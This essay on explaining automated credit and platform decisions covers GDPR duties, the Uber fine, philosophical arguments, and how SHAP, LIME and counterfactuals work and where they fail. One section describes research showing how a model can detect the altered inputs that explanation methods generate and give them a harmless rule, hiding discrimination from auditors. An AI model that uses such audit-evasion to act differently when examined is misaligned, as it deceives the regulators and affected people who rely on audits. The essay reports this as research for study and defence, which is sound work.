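The draft distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should offer a general explanation to everyone, usually before the decision, covering the kinds of data they use and how much weight each factor has overall. The specific explanation is for a person who asks about her own case, and includes the data used, the weight of each factor in her decision, intermediate results such as scores, and how all this led to the outcome. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the organisation normally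 has one month to reply, and up to two more months if the request is complex.

The regulator recommends starting with a short overview that includes the person's rights and the data that mattered most, with links to more detail. It advises against words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found unclear. Its example of bad wording is a refusal that cites a high score on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version says that the amount the applicant asked to borrow had the greatest influence. This is easy to understand, but it doesn't tell her how much less she should have asked for.

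The most demanding part concerns the choice of model. The regulator regards small regression models, like our lender's, as easy to explain. More complex models need post-hoc methods that weight the factors or produce counterfactuals. The draft cites a study which found that none of these methods yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. The regulator sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models. An organisation should therefore find out before launch whether it can explain its decisions. Asking a large language model to explain its own output doesn't count as an explanation, because the model can't examine its own parameters or training.

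The draft follows the court on trade secrets. A general worry about business interests, or about applicants gaming the system, doesn't justify limiting an explanation. Hogan Lovells notes that an organisation with a concrete reason to withhold information must still explain what it can, and tell the person that it is withholding something and why.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber in August 2026 for the way it had blocked drivers from its platform between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French regulator passed the complaint to the Dutch one because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

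Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The Dutch regulator found that low ratings also led to automatic suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, explains that these suspensions and removals counted as automated decisions because no person took part and a blocked driver could no longer earn money through the platform.

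The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches. Uber broke the ban in Article 22, and it told drivers less about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires when an organisation collects personal data. Uber has since stopped both practices. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

Uber denies ever having automated permanent removals, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that drivers could challenge them. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people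 the conduct affected over the whole period. The regulator hasn't published its own count.

The fine reflects Uber's size. PPC Land puts it at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%. The final amount could be much lower, since an analysis from May 2026 found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was being challenged.

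The case is less useful as a precedent on explanation than the size of the fine suggests. The published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two breaches, and the regulator's public statements focus on the lack of a human reviewer. An organisation that wants to avoid a similar fine could add a reviewer and explain no more than before. Experiments can test whether that reviewer would correct many of the software's mistakes.

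### A refusal letter for the running example

Taken together, the European duties and the Dutch draft suggest that our lender should write something like this:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. Our software made this decision by calculating a credit score, and no member of staff was involved. You scored 330 points, and we lend to people who score 380 or more. Every applicant starts with 300 points. You gained 140 for the income of £35,000 you gave on your application form. You lost 60 for one missed payment and 50 for using 50% of your credit limit. Both came from your credit report, and we enclose the entries we used, with the name of the agency that supplied them. Please check this information and tell us if the missed payment is not yours. Without it you would have scored 390, and we would have approved the loan. If the information is correct, any one of these changes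 would have brought you to 380: an income of £47,500, no balance on your credit accounts, or an income of £40,000 together with credit use of 20%. We do not guarantee that our scoring will be the same when you next apply. You have the right to give us your side, to challenge this decision and to ask a member of staff to review it. The reviewer has the authority to approve your loan. You also have the right to complain to the data protection regulator or go to court.

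This letter gives the applicant much more information than the reason codes that American lenders send. It includes the disputed record, which only she can recognise as someone else's, before the advice on paying down her credit card. But a lender could send a letter like this to every refused applicant and still be using a poor model.

The letter includes no justification for the weights or the threshold. The applicant also doesn't learn how many people who score 330 would have repaid, or whether another model with the same overall accuracy would have approved her.

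She also can't tell whether the software is working properly. With the coding error that turns 50% into 0.5, the letter would state that she lost half a point for credit use and that another £125 of income would have been enough.

A letter explaining one decision can reveal discrimination, but only if the model uses a protected characteristic directly. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. If the lender had used his postcode or shopping habits as an indirect indicator of language, the explanation would have shown him only a postcode or a list of shops. Finding indirect discrimination of this kind requires comparing many applicants.

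The letter was easy to write because the formula is short. With a complex model, the lender would need a post-hoc explanation method, and the letter would be only as accurate as that method.

### Whether people are owed an explanation

The best-known philosophical defence of the right is Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes this defence as founded on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People's lives depend on institutions whose rules they didn't write. To look after their own interests, they need to know enough about those rules to plan around them and to object when an institution gets their case wrong. On this view, our applicant has a claim to the letter even if the lender's decision was correct, because without it she can't decide sensibly what to do next.

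In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already questioned how much such a right could achieve. They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to use explanations to police the systems that judge them, and that a formal right could give a false impression that somebody is in control. They had more hope for duties that don't depend on individual complaints, such as assessing a system's risks before launch and certifying it. The previous section's cases support their argument, since thousands of people in Michigan and Australia had to individually fight errors that an agency could have found by testing. A Dutch survey of 1,480 residents, reported by PPC Land, also supports it, as nearly two in five didn't know that they could ask for a person to step in. This is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, but it doesn't justify the lender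 withholding one from an applicant who asks.

Other critics, including several philosophers cited by Huang and Grote, object that the right demands more openness from software than anyone expects of human officials or service companies. This objection has some force against a demand for a complete account of a complex model, because no loan officer could fully explain her own thinking either. It is much weaker against the letter above. A loan officer could also have written most of that letter, which gives the facts the lender relied on, where they came from, and what would have changed the answer.

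Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. A program that generates them usually looks for a small change that would reverse the decision, and that change often has nothing to do with the error. It might advise our applicant only to earn more and use less credit, and never mention the missed payment. They propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. An applicant who knows that she has never missed a payment could then test that, though she would still have to find the fault herself. They hold the model's developers and the organisation using it responsible for showing that it is reliable in general.

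Górski argues that people are owed a justification instead. He observes that developers created most explanation methods for their own use, to find faults and improve models. Their output confuses people without technical training and doesn't tell them what to do. A bank that passes it on can formally comply with the law without helping the customer understand the decision, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

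Górski's alternative uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should be held to the same standard. He therefore reads the right in the Consumer Credit Directive broadly, to include the legal and factual reasons for a refusal. He finds support in European guidelines that ask organisations to say why they consider each category of data relevant, and in the Berlin data protection authority, which has required a justification for an automated decision.

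Górski is right that the model letter lacks a justification. With one, our applicant could dispute the lender's policy as well as its facts. But his reading goes further than the Court of Justice did in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where it asked for the procedure and principles actually applied.

The comparison with judges also has a weakness. A judge is supposed to give the reasons she acted on, and a higher court can overturn her judgment if those reasons are unsound. But a bank could write a persuasive defence of a refusal without looking at what its software did. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft such justifications, but warns that they can present false information as fact. A well-argued letter about the risks of lending to people who miss payments wouldn't help our applicant unless it also showed her the entry that belongs to someone else.

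## How the main explanation methods work, and what has been proved about their limits

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations are three common post-hoc methods for explaining a complex model's decisions. Each runs the model on chosen inputs and analyzes the outputs, so none requires access to the model's inner workings. Our lender's formula is short enough for a reader to check the methods' results by hand.

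### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains a score by comparing it with the average score. Our applicant scored 330 and the average is 390, so SHAP divides the difference of −60 among her three features. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed differently.

For a set $J$ of her features, the program calculates $v(J)$, the score the lender would expect if it knew only those features and drew the rest from other applicants' records. If the lender knows nothing about her, it expects 390. If it knows only her income, it expects 370, because she earns £5,000 less than average and each £1,000 adds 4 points.

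| What the lender knows about her | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 390 |
| Income | 370 |
| Missed payment | 360 |
| Credit use | 380 |
| Income and missed payment | 340 |
| Income and credit use | 360 |
| Missed payment and credit use | 350 |
| All three | 330 |

The share of feature $j$, in the notation of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, is

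$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq [d]\setminus j} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup j) - v(J)\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $|J|$ is the number in the set $J$. The final bracket is the change in the expected score when the lender learns feature $j$ after already knowing those in $J$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly those in $J$ come before $j$. The share is therefore the average change over every order.

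The expected score falls from 390 to 360 if the lender learns about the missed payment first, and from 360 to 330 if the lender learns about it last. The drop is 30 in every order, so the missed payment's share is −30. The same calculation gives −20 for income and −10 for credit use, and the three shares add up to −60.

The order matters when features interact. Suppose the lender takes another 24 points from anyone who has a missed payment and also uses at least 50% of their credit limit, and that half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. The average applicant then loses 6 points to this penalty. If we learn about our applicant's missed payment first, her expected penalty rises from 6 points to 12, a change of 6, but if we already know her credit use, it rises from 12 to 24, a change of 12. SHAP averages the two changes and assigns 9 points to the missed payment.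 It assigns 9 to credit use in the same way. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but the model doesn't determine how the penalty should be divided.

With 20 features there are more than a million sets to consider, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

### LIME

LIME, which dates from 2016, measures how the model's score changes when an applicant's details change slightly. It generates many fictional applicants who resemble her, such as one earning £34,000 with 55% credit use and another earning £37,000 with no missed payments. It then runs the model on all of them, fits a linear regression to the scores, and gives the regression's weights as the explanation.

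For our lender's formula, the regression gives 4 points per £1,000 of income, −60 per missed payment and −1 per percentage point of credit use, because a linear regression can match a linear formula exactly. For other models, the result depends on how much the invented people differ from the applicant. If the lender gave a bonus of 30 points to everyone earning over £36,000, a program that varied her income by a few hundred pounds would miss the bonus, while one that varied it by £5,000 would give income a weight far above 4 points per £1,000.

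### Counterfactual explanations

In its original form, the counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that reverses the decision. If $x_0$ is her data and $c(x)$ is the decision for data $x$, this is the change $v$ that minimizes $\lVert v \rVert$ subject to $c(x_0 + v) \neq c(x_0)$.

For our applicant, any one of three changes would be enough: an income of £47,500, no missed payment, or no credit used. To say which change is smallest, the lender must decide how to compare pounds with percentage points. One option is to measure each change against how much applicants typically vary. If they typically vary by £15,000 in income and 25 percentage points in credit use, earning £12,500 more is a change of 0.83 units and clearing the balance is a change of 2. Earning £10,650 more and cutting credit use by 7.4 percentage points also adds exactly 50 points to the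 score, and this combined change is smaller still, at 0.77 units. Many programs are designed to favour changes to one or two features because people find them easier to follow.

Finding the smallest change is easy for a short formula but often computationally hard for a complex model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) also proves that, under certain assumptions, even getting close to the smallest change is hard. In practice, programs use shortcuts that find a fairly small change but don't guarantee that it is the smallest. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists properties that people might want from a counterfactual method and proves that no method can have certain combinations of them.

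### Two explanations of one refusal

SHAP and counterfactuals explain different things about the same refusal, so using one in place of the other leads to mistakes. Credit use has the smallest SHAP share, at −10, but clearing our applicant's balance would be enough to get her the loan. Income has twice that share, but raising it to the average would not be enough. Removing her one missed payment would add 60 points, twice its SHAP share, because SHAP compares it with the average of 0.5 missed payments rather than with none.

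SHAP shares also don't depend on the threshold. If the lender lowered it to 330, our applicant would get the loan, but the shares would stay the same. An applicant earning £40,000 would have an income share of zero, even though another £10,000 would still add 40 points to her score. SHAP is useful to a caseworker who wants to know what makes an applicant unusual, but a counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision.

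Someone who knows the average income and that the formula is linear can convert one answer into the other. She divides her income share of −20 by her shortfall of £5,000 and finds that each £1,000 adds 4 points. But if the score could rise, fall or jump between £35,000 and £40,000, she couldn't work out from the −20 how another £1,000 would change her score. How useful an explanation is therefore depends on what its reader already knows about the model.

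### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues turn this dependence on prior knowledge into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Once she learns her score, she can discard every model that would have given her a different one, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Once she gets an explanation, she can also discard the models that don't fit it, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ other people and list every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it shortens this list:

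$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

Although the definition refers to other people, it also matters for the applicant's own plans, because the model will treat her as a new case if she earns £5,000 more next year.

This requirement is easy to meet, since an explanation only has to exclude one combination of scores. A letter that only repeated her score would fail, even though it would be faithful to the model. Günther and colleagues prove that common methods also fail when the model could be arbitrarily complex. Their results cover decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and anchors, which are rules such as "most people with a missed payment and an income below £38,000 are refused". The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of questions used to sort any one person.

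| Method | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how steeply the score changes at the applicant's exact data) | Any smooth function, even with a limit on steepness | A smooth function whose steepness is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree with a known maximum depth |
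| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree with a known maximum depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the types above | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for ordinary counterfactuals is short. Suppose a letter tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £47,500. Suppose also that there are 100 other applicants, whose details all differ from one another's and from hers at either income. A decision tree that asks enough questions can separate all these people, so it can give the 100 any list of decisions while still refusing our applicant and approving her at £47,500. The letter is therefore consistent with every possible list, including one on which an otherwise identical person earning £47,600 is refused.

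This argument doesn't apply to the nearest counterfactual, because that describes decisions across a whole region. If no smaller change would get our applicant accepted, the lender refuses everyone who is closer to the applicant than that counterfactual. But practical programs can't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

Limiting depth helps because a shallow tree can sort people into only a few groups. A tree of depth three has at most eight. Our applicant takes up one group, so the tree can still give any seven other people any scores. If the tree also has to fit a counterfactual, that takes up another group and reduces the number to six. The explanation is informative, but it rules out very little. Günther and colleagues accept this, and describe being informative as necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

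The result for SHAP holds even for additive models, where the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature and SHAP recovers how far each contribution is from its average. Our lender's formula is additive. But if each contribution could be an arbitrarily jagged function, SHAP would give the effect of earning exactly £35,000 without showing what happens at £35,100.

Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explained cases, so a consumer group with a thousand refusal letters still couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions about other people. The group might reasonably conclude that some patterns were very unlikely, but the definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty.

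The proofs also assume that features vary continuously, so that no two applicants match exactly. But missed payments are counted in whole numbers. If another applicant could have exactly the details in our applicant's counterfactual, the letter would be informative in the technical sense, but only about people with those details.

### Whether a higher income would help

An applicant may want only a small part of this information, such as whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can be no better than guessing even at answering that question.

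The theorem covers every feature attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the gap between the person's score and the average. It is linear if, when applied to an additive model, it gives each feature the share it would get if its contribution were considered alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is often used for neural networks.

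Suppose an applicant has some rule for reading these shares, such as "if my income share is negative, earning more will help". Consider how often the rule correctly says "help" for the model on which it does worst among those where earning more helps. Consider also how often it correctly says "harm" for the worst model among those where earning more does harm. Statisticians call these rates specificity and sensitivity, and the theorem states that

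$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so it already reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the shares can do better.

An applicant can't tell from the SHAP value for her income whether a pay rise would help her. Suppose she earns £35,000, and that income contributes 100 points in each of two models. Around that income, one model adds 4 points for every extra £1,000 and the other subtracts 4. The two models score much higher and lower incomes so that the average contribution across all applicants is 120 in both. SHAP subtracts that average from her 100 points and gives −20 for both models, although an extra £1,000 would raise her score in one and lower it in the other.

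The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and that some of the people she is compared with lie outside that range. The second is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but our lender's formula is not, because each £1,000 is worth 4 points at every income.

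This result is about the worst case, and a rule that fails on the worst model can still work on most others. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over a family of simple curves with one feature. The attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these curves.

Their remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. A lender that wants to know whether a higher income would help our applicant can score her again at £36,000, £37,000 and so on. It is harder to find out whether small changes to any of ten features affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change as its inputs change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

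LIME and some versions of SHAP also run the model many times, but they hide or replace features at random and infer the explanation from the model's outputs. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats this process as a noisy communication channel with limited capacity. If the explanation contains more detail than the channel can carry, these methods can't recover it reliably, even if a simple and correct explanation exists.

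### Errors nearby and errors in the case itself

An applicant who thinks the lender was wrong might look for something odd in an explanation. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. The nearest counterfactual showed that the tree would have approved a request for 38 marks more. This breaks two sensible rules of thumb: lenders should treat very similar people alike, and asking for a bigger loan shouldn't improve someone's chances.

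The applicant would have good reason to complain, but the lender could answer that its mistake was to approve loans of 1,382 marks. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, and the explanation doesn't show which. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that whenever a counterfactual conflicts with a correct rule of thumb about similar people, the conflict shows only that the lender decides wrongly about somebody near the applicant.

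In one of their constructed examples, a lender should approve people whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles every chance below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% is estimated at 40% and refused. The counterfactual shows that the same applicant would be approved with a true chance of 26%, because the model would estimate 52%. This exposes a real error in the model, even though the refusal was correct.

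LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its weights run in the wrong direction, and the regression fits the model closely enough, then some estimate near the applicant is inaccurate. That error may not affect any decision. A model might estimate an 80% chance of repaying for an applicant whose true chance is 60%, and a 70% chance for another whose true chance is 65%. The second applicant is more likely to repay but gets the lower estimate, yet the lender is right to approve both.

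All these results assume that the rule of thumb is correct, but it may not be. For example, a lender can properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that people with very high incomes sometimes have irregular earnings.

An explanation that looks normal does not prove that the decision was correct either. SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual program would all describe our lender's formula accurately, and their explanations would break no rule of thumb, even if the missed payment was another person's and had been attributed to the applicant by mistake.

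The German example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the one closest to approval, and deliberately used a tree with no limit on its depth. The tree classified 68% of the people in the test data correctly, which is worse than approving everyone, since 70% of the people in the records were good risks. A lender that validated its model properly wouldn't use this tree.

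### Three kinds of evidence against a decision

The three grounds for reversal that Freiesleben and colleagues accept (predictive multiplicity, wrong data and neglected evidence) bear on the decision itself.

Equally good models can disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that wherever a model makes errors, another model could make the same number of errors about different people. Suppose two models each decide 900 out of 1,000 cases correctly. They agree on every case if they are wrong about the same 100 people, but disagree on 200 if they are wrong about entirely different people.

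Imagine that our lender repeats its training process 100 times, and that 70 of the resulting models refuse our applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is the right decision on her features, 30 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70 are wrong. A model picked at random from this process therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \geq \min\{P(\text{approve}),\ P(\text{refuse})\}$$

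where the probabilities are over the arbitrary choices made in training.

This is a good reason for someone to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to approve her, because the formula doesn't show which group of models is right. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend measuring how much the models disagree about each person and having people review the cases with the most disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead describes ways to adjust the models in a Rashomon set (a group of equally good models) so that they disagree less, with some loss of accuracy. Adjusting them makes a decision depend less on chance, but as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses, models that agree can still be wrong.

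The inequality also assumes that the applicant's data are accurate. If all 100 models use a file that wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment, all 100 might refuse her.

If the missed payment on our applicant's record belongs to someone else, wrong data is the most useful ground for contesting the decision. The formal argument assumes that the model decides correctly when it has accurate data. A lender can hardly dispute this without admitting that it shouldn't be using the model. But SHAP can't reveal that an entry is false. Freiesleben and colleagues, much like Huang and Grote, propose letting people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether an error matters.

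Facts that the model leaves out can matter even if everything in the file is correct. Suppose the missed payment is hers, but she has £20,000 in savings, which the formula doesn't include. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with extra features makes no more wrong decisions on average than an ideal model without them. This supports letting her submit evidence of her savings, but it doesn't prove that the lender should approve her. The lender has no model that includes savings, so she would have to persuade a member of staff that her savings change her chance of repaying. The proof also assumes that the lender has the extra information about everyone. In practice, it would come mainly from refused applicants with something favourable to report.

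Some evidence from real disputes suggests that people with access to this kind of material succeed more often. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those who obtained none. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding may also exaggerate it. Stewart coded all the cases alone and, in borderline ones, counted people as having some access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have stronger cases anyway.

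### How far the proofs apply to models in use

A lender could object that these theorems concern models that could behave in almost any way, while its own model was trained on real data and behaves sensibly. Some evidence supports this objection. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, concludes that conflict between equally good models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. Their predictions can overlap heavily even when there are many such models.

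The evidence on SHAP is less reassuring. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of records, though not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect this is because the networks trained on tables were fairly simple. Each test used only 20 examples per dataset, but the results are evidence that the theorem is relevant to real models.

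Knowing a limit on a model's complexity may not help much either. The German credit tree had a depth of 16, which allows up to 65,536 groups. By the counting argument above, someone who knew only this limit and received an ordinary counterfactual couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions about 65,000 other people, far more than the 1,000 in the whole dataset.

Other defenders of these methods would say that their main purpose was never to help people contest decisions. This is a fair reply for developers. If a developer learns that a model reverses a refusal when the applicant asks for 38 marks more, the developer has found a fault worth fixing and doesn't need to know which of the two decisions was wrong. Günther and colleagues agree that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding faults and exploring data.

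The reply works less well for recourse, because applicants rarely make exactly the change in the letter. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a bank tells a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account that she needs $14,000. She plans to earn more and save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 and on a higher income when she reapplies. The letter gave no guarantee for a 34-year-old with that income. With a complex model, her age or her pay rise could cancel the effect of her savings.

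The paper's solution is an explanation card, which gives the range of circumstances in which the advice holds. For our applicant, a card might state that an income of £47,500 or more will be enough as long as she has no further missed payments and her credit use doesn't rise above 50%. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a range is informative even if the model is otherwise unrestricted. The range could still be tiny, but then the applicant would see from the card how little she can rely on the advice.

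Cards can also reveal strange behaviour in a model. One card in the paper, generated from German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks, with the caveat that the advice stops being valid if she opens a checking account. A bank that sent this card would have to explain why opening an account might lead it to refuse someone a loan.

For SHAP, a card shows how much the model's output could change as one feature changes, so a reader can see whether the SHAP values are a fair guide. When features interact strongly, the range of possible changes is often so wide that the card serves mainly as a warning against drawing conclusions from the SHAP values.

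The theorems show that a method can't be trusted on every model of a certain type, but they don't show that any particular letter is misleading. That depends on the lender's model, which the lender can examine but the applicant can't. The lender can also limit the model's complexity, or choose one simple enough to need no post-hoc method. It can test the advice in its letters by running the model on applicants who follow it only roughly, such as those with a slightly higher income than the letter specified or a different credit balance. It is therefore reasonable to expect the lender, rather than the applicant, to check its explanations and show that they are accurate.

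## Computer tests of whether explanations report the real causes of a decision

To test a model's explanations, researchers find out independently what drives its decisions and compare that with the explanations. They either write the model's rule themselves, so they know the causes in advance, or change one detail of a case and see whether the decision changes.

### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

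In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided purely by race or gender, then disguised them so that LIME and SHAP would attribute the decisions to something harmless.

The disguise works because the altered records that both methods feed to the model look different from real ones. LIME, for example, might give our loan applicant 0.7 missed payments. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise altered records and used it to switch between two rules:

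$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the discriminatory rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real applicants get their decisions from $f$, while the explanation method gets most of its data from $\psi$.

On the German credit records, $f$ used only gender and $\psi$ used only loan payments as a share of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of the test applicants. On two American datasets, where $f$ used race, LIME ranked a meaningless invented feature first every time. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless feature as a decoy, the disguise removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. With two decoys, it did so in only 67% and 71% of cases on the American data. The models built to fool SHAP also imitated $f$ less accurately, matching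 it on 75% to 91% of real records.

These results show that a dishonest lender could deceive a regulator that relies on LIME or SHAP, even if the regulator runs the methods itself. They don't show how often anyone does this. A simple count of approvals by gender among real applicants would have revealed the discrimination.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. But the literature that Günther and colleagues reviewed in November 2026 includes newer ways to manipulate explanations, a method for developing models that always come with harmless explanations, and a finding that explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

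### Honest methods that disagree

Explanation methods can conflict without any manipulation, as our lender's simple formula shows. The gradient is how much the score changes when a feature rises by one unit. Another common method, "gradient × input", multiplies that number by the applicant's value for that feature.

| Method | Income | Missed payment | Credit use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −20 | −30 | −10 |
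| Gradient | +4 | −60 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | +140 | −60 | −50 |

Every number in the table is correct. SHAP counts our applicant's income against her because it compares her with the average applicant, while gradient × input counts it in her favour because it compares her with someone who earns nothing. A lender could truthfully tell her either that her income lowered her score or that it was the largest positive factor.

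Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 of them had often run into conflicts of this sort. Most cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

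$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

For our applicant, SHAP and gradient × input have the same top two features, so their feature agreement is 1. Their rank agreement, which also requires each feature to be in the same position, is 0.

Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on several types of model. For a neural network trained on the records of American defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven, and stronger still on news articles, where every word is a feature. But on images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely. In a separate online study, practitioners responded to conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

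*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would make a lender's letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement can also be useful. Slack and colleagues found that a disguise designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so a regulator who ran both would have noticed a conflict worth investigating.

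The table suggests that many disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. A lender should therefore choose its method before it sees the results, and state what it compares the applicant with. Otherwise it can pick whichever explanation is most convenient in each case.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks organisations should avoid the problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, and the lender could use it to make the decisions. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether the explanation in her letter is one of the wrong ones.

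Organisations usually accept this because they believe complex models are more accurate. Rudin calls this belief a myth for data with meaningful features, such as income and payment history. If many different models fit the data about equally well, she expects at least one of them to be simple. In her best-known example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It is also easier to check the inputs of a short rule for typing errors than those of a secret formula that takes in dozens of answers.

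Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. She also proposes a milder rule requiring organisations that sell opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The theorems of Günther and colleagues also support the conjecture that explanations of individual decisions can be useful for every applicant only if the model is already simple, at least for tabular data (records in rows and columns, like our lender's).

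### Whether simple models lose accuracy

Much of the evidence supports Rudin. Some of it comes from additive models that are more flexible than our lender's formula. In these models, the points for income might rise steeply up to £30,000 and then level off, but a person can still see what each feature contributed.

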